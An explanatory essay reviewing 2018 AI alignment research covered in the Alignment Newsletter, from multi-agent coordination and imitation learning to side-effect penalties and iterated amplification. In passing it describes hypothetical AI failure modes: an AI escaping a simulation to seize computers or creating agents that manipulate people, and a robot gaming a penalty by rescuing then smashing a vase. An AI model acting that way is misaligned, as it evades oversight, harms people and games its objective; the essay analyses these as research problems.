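The players repeat the game many times. At each step, chance picks one player, who may draw a new action at random. The higher the last payoff, the less likely the player is to draw. A number α, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly a good payoff discourages the player from changing. A convenient rule of this kind is

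probability of drawing a new action = e^(−αu)

where u is the last payoff. If α is about 2.3, a player always draws after a payoff of 0, draws 10% of the time after a payoff of 1, and draws 1% of the time after a payoff of 2. With only two actions, half of the draws land on the action the player already had.

Two players who are both at A therefore stay there for about 20 steps on average. Then one of them draws B, and the payoff drops to 0. The next player picked at random is certain to draw, and the pair soon ends up either back at A or at B, with equal probability. At B they stay for about 200 steps, ten times as long as at A.

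In the long run, the share of time the players spend at any joint action is proportional to e^(αu). In the example, the weights are 100 for both at B, 10 for both at A, and 1 for each of the two mismatches, so both players are at B 100/112 of the time, or 89%. Doubling α raises that to 99%, and a high enough α brings it arbitrarily close to 100%.

| | α ≈ 2.3 | α ≈ 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a draw after a payoff of 1 | 10% | 1% |
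| Chance of a draw after a payoff of 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Long-run share of time with both at B | 89% | 99% |
| Average number of steps to get from both at A to both at B | 44 | 404 |

The last row illustrates Shah's objection. He liked the post for giving an explicit construction for trading off exploration against sticking with what works when there are several agents. But a high α, which makes the long-run result nearly optimal, also makes the players explore so little that they can take a very long time to find the best joint action. Shah thought this would make the method hard to use in practice. He suggested replacing the random exploration with reasoning about the game and the other players. As far as he understood, Taylor planned something similar using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

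The example also makes the method look better than it may be, since it has only four joint actions. Thirty players with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions, and if only one of those has a high payoff, the earlier payoffs don't help the players find it. Taylor's result shows that individual players following a simple rule can eventually do what is best for the group, but it doesn't make that outcome any easier to find.

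*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* notes that when players have to act separately, computing even a nearly optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Researchers have had some success by letting a team coordinate through what all its members know. The Bayesian action decoder, a program that does this, can handle two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. However, it relies on approximations that can keep it from finding the best joint policy.

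A later theorem gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to use. CHAI (2021) announced work by Scott Emmons, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on common-payoff games in which all players follow the same strategy. They proved that if no small change to the shared strategy would improve the payoff, then no single player can do better by deviating. The result applies to any training method that improves a shared strategy in small steps until no small step improves it further, and it holds despite small errors in the payoff or the strategy.

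The guarantee wouldn't get the two players from A to B, though. If each plays B with probability q, the expected payoff is (1 − q)² + 2q². At q = 0 the payoff is 1, and raising q slightly lowers it, so a training method that starts there will stay there. The theorem still holds because neither player can improve on this alone. Taylor's procedure does escape, but it takes a long time.

Taylor had written about a different obstacle to coordination in a post that Shah summarized in #16. Two agents again need to choose the same action. X is worth 1 and Y is worth u, a value between 0 and 2 that each agent measures with a little noise. They can agree on a policy beforehand, but must then act independently. They should choose X when u is 0 and Y when u is 2, so at some value of u in between, each is equally likely to choose either. At that value they fail to match half the time. They can do much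 better with a shared coin, flipped after they measure u. Shah called this a "cool result" but declined to speculate on how it relates to alignment, saying that this was not his area.

### Imitating several people at once

#18 has a more practical paper on groups of agents, by Jiaming Song and colleagues. It extends a method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which one network tries to behave like a human expert and a second network tries to tell the two apart. The first network's reward is high when it fools the second. This avoids having to write a reward by hand, which is useful when the programmer can demonstrate a task more easily than specify it.

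Song and colleagues developed a method for imitating a group of experts who react to one another. It can infer a separate reward for each agent and has three versions. The cooperative version assumes that all agents share a reward, the competitive version assumes that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the third assumes neither. In several simple games, the version that matched the game did better than copying the experts' actions directly or running ordinary GAIL once for each agent. It also did better in a task with a plank where conditions changed between training and testing.

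Shah thought settings with several agents were very important, because an AI will have to deal with more than one person. But he wasn't sure the paper addressed what makes these settings hard. Its theory assumes that the agents' learning problem has a single solution. The two-player game above breaks this assumption, because A and B are both equilibria, and an imitator has to work out which one the experts have settled on.

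Shah also complained that the learned policies ignore the history of play. An agent without memory can't learn tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy is a well-known way to sustain cooperation between players whose interests conflict. Shah added that the whole field worked this way at the time, so he did not hold it against this paper in particular.

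### Imitating an expert's caution

Issue #20 covers another extension of GAIL, by Jonathan Lacotte and colleagues. An imitator can match an expert's average performance and still be more dangerous. Suppose an expert driver gets a penalty of 1 on every trip, while the imitator gets 0 on nine trips out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Both average 1. Lacotte and colleagues therefore added a constraint on conditional value-at-risk, the average penalty over some worst fraction of cases. Over the worst tenth of trips, the expert averages 1 and the imitator averages 10, so the constraint would rule out this imitator.

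The method has to infer the costs from the expert's behavior and measures risk by those inferred costs, so it could miss a danger that the demonstrations don't reveal. In tests on two simulated walking robots, it performed better than both GAIL and an earlier risk-sensitive method.

Shah thought sensitivity to risk seemed useful for safety. But under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent with consistent preferences maximizes expected utility, which seemed to him to make extra caution a mistake. He resolved this by considering long time spans. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day, and a shortcut would raise this to 1.05 but carry a 1% chance each day of destroying the machine. For a single day, the shortcut is worth taking. Over 1,000 days, a machine that never takes the shortcut earns 1,000, while one that always takes it earns about 105 on average. An agent that maximizes its expected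 total will therefore avoid the shortcut without any aversion to risk.

Shah suspected that people give too little weight to long time spans and need a habit of caution to compensate. He extended this argument to AI safety as a whole, suggesting that human caution might be good enough for decisions that matter over a lifetime but too weak for those that affect the very distant future, and that people should therefore deliberately take more care over existential risks. He called this "a lot more speculative than most of my opinions". To test part of the argument, he proposed training ordinary agents on long tasks with a few disastrous actions and seeing whether they become cautious without special instruction.

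### An AI that cares only about a virtual world

In a post that Shah summarized in #18, Alex Mennen considered an AI that optimizes a simulated world and has no preferences about the physical one. Such an AI might realize that it could break out and seize more computers, but it would have no reason to, since nothing in the physical world would improve the simulation it cares about. People could watch what it builds and copy the useful designs.

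Mennen warned that a design that is harmless in the simulation may be harmful when copied into the real world. For example, the AI might create another agent that behaves reasonably in the toy world but, once someone builds it in the real world, discovers that it can manipulate people.

Shah doubted the first step as well. Even an AI that cares only about a simulation would have a reason to acquire more real computing power, because it could use that power to work out what to do in the simulation. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it want the result of running itself without modification or extra computation, which Shah thought would be very hard. He also found it difficult to imagine a virtual world similar enough to the real one for its solutions to carry over. The proposal needs that similarity to be useful, but a closer match would also give the AI more opportunity to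 learn things that work on real people.

### Penalizing side effects

If a robot's reward depends only on carrying a box across a room, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a disruption that the task does not require. In June 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a general penalty for side effects in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*. Neither #18 nor #20 lists the paper, but the topic came up at the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague, which Michaël Trazzi summarized on LessWrong on 11 August.

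The penalty compares the current state of the world, s_t, with a baseline state, s′_t, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty.

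For example, if a robot can stand in three places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can reach a state and 0 if it can't. A robot that has done nothing can still reach all 12. Once it breaks a vase, it can no longer reach the six states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 6/12 = 0.5. Breaking the second vase raises the penalty to 9/12 = 0.75. Walking around the vases adds no penalty, because the robot can always walk back.

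Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing the room, loses 0.1 for the time a detour takes, and receives the penalty once, at the end. With β = 1, it gets 0.9 by going around and 0.5 by breaking one vase, so it goes around. With β = 0.1, it gets 0.95 by breaking the vase, so it breaks it. Someone still has to decide how much side effects should matter when choosing β.

Averaging over all states fixes a flaw in a simpler penalty, which only checks whether the agent can still return to the baseline. If a task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, the agent can't return to the baseline afterward, so the simpler penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage.

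The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, including changes made by others. A robot in a restaurant would have an incentive to stop customers from eating, because eating a meal is irreversible. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the robot done nothing, this incentive disappears, because the customers would have eaten anyway.

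But that baseline can cause another problem if the penalty counts every difference from it. For example, a robot might earn a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore does best by rescuing the vase for the reward and then smashing it to avoid the penalty. Relative reachability counts only losses of reachable states, which is the purpose of the "max" in the formula. The robot isn't penalized for saving the vase, because more states are reachable with an intact vase than with a broken one.

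Krakovna and colleagues tested these cases in small grid worlds. Of the penalties they compared, only relative reachability produced the behavior they wanted in every case. This is good evidence that it avoids the particular mistakes they identified, but they designed the tests to bring out those mistakes.

The most obvious objection is that no one can list all the states of the real world, let alone work out which are reachable. A designer could use a representative sample instead, but choosing it would require some of the judgment that a general penalty is supposed to avoid. The formula also treats all states as equally important, but people care far more about some losses than others.

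Alexander Turner's related proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Shah responded that autumn with a broader doubt. He thought it would be hard for any such measure to avoid depending on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do something useful. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues revised their own method to use a baseline Turner had suggested, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

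### What would have happened otherwise

A baseline of inaction is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Several theoretical posts in the August issues concern counterfactuals. In #18, Shah summarized one by Nisan, who pointed out that counterfactuals can be defined in many ways and that a single definition can often give several answers. For physical events, a causal model can pick out the right answer, such as that a vase would still be standing if a robot hadn't bumped into it. No such method existed for logical counterfactuals, which ask, for example, what would follow if a fixed program returned an output that it does not return.

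An agent that is a program runs into this problem when it reasons about what would happen if it chose differently. In another post in #18, the LessWrong user shminux tries to reconcile decision theory with a deterministic world, in which nobody can really choose anything. shminux proposes in the title that decisions "are about learning what world you live in". Shah summarized the post in a sentence and gave no opinion. #20 links to Chris Leong's post on logical counterfactuals without summarizing it. That post drew 26 comments on LessWrong, more than twice as many as Taylor's.

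In #20, Shah also linked without comment to *Entropic Regret I*, Vanessa Kosoy's post on how well an agent can learn in a deterministic environment. In #22, he briefly summarized a question from Kosoy about how much computation reinforcement learning needs when some mistakes are permanent.

These questions became easier for newcomers to follow when the Alignment Forum launched. *Alignment Newsletter 31* covers the start of a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act in. Standard theory assumes the agent is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the problems with this assumption into four groups.

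### Iterated amplification

The launch also included a series on iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training an AI on questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current AI, and combines their answers. If the person is assessing a plan for a new drug, for example, one copy might look into side effects while another checks the statistics. Programmers then train a new AI to give these combined answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new AI to answer harder questions. Christiano hoped that each AI would stay as trustworthy as the person who guided it. This depends on whether people can break up difficult questions this way and whether small errors in training add up over many rounds.

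Neither #18 nor #20 has an item on the proposal, but Shah gave it its own category in #31. In October 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published a first test of it, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their system learned to solve several simple algorithmic problems, with a short program in place of the person. The experiment showed that the training loop can work when someone already knows how to break the problem up, but it did not test whether people could break up the questions Christiano had in mind.
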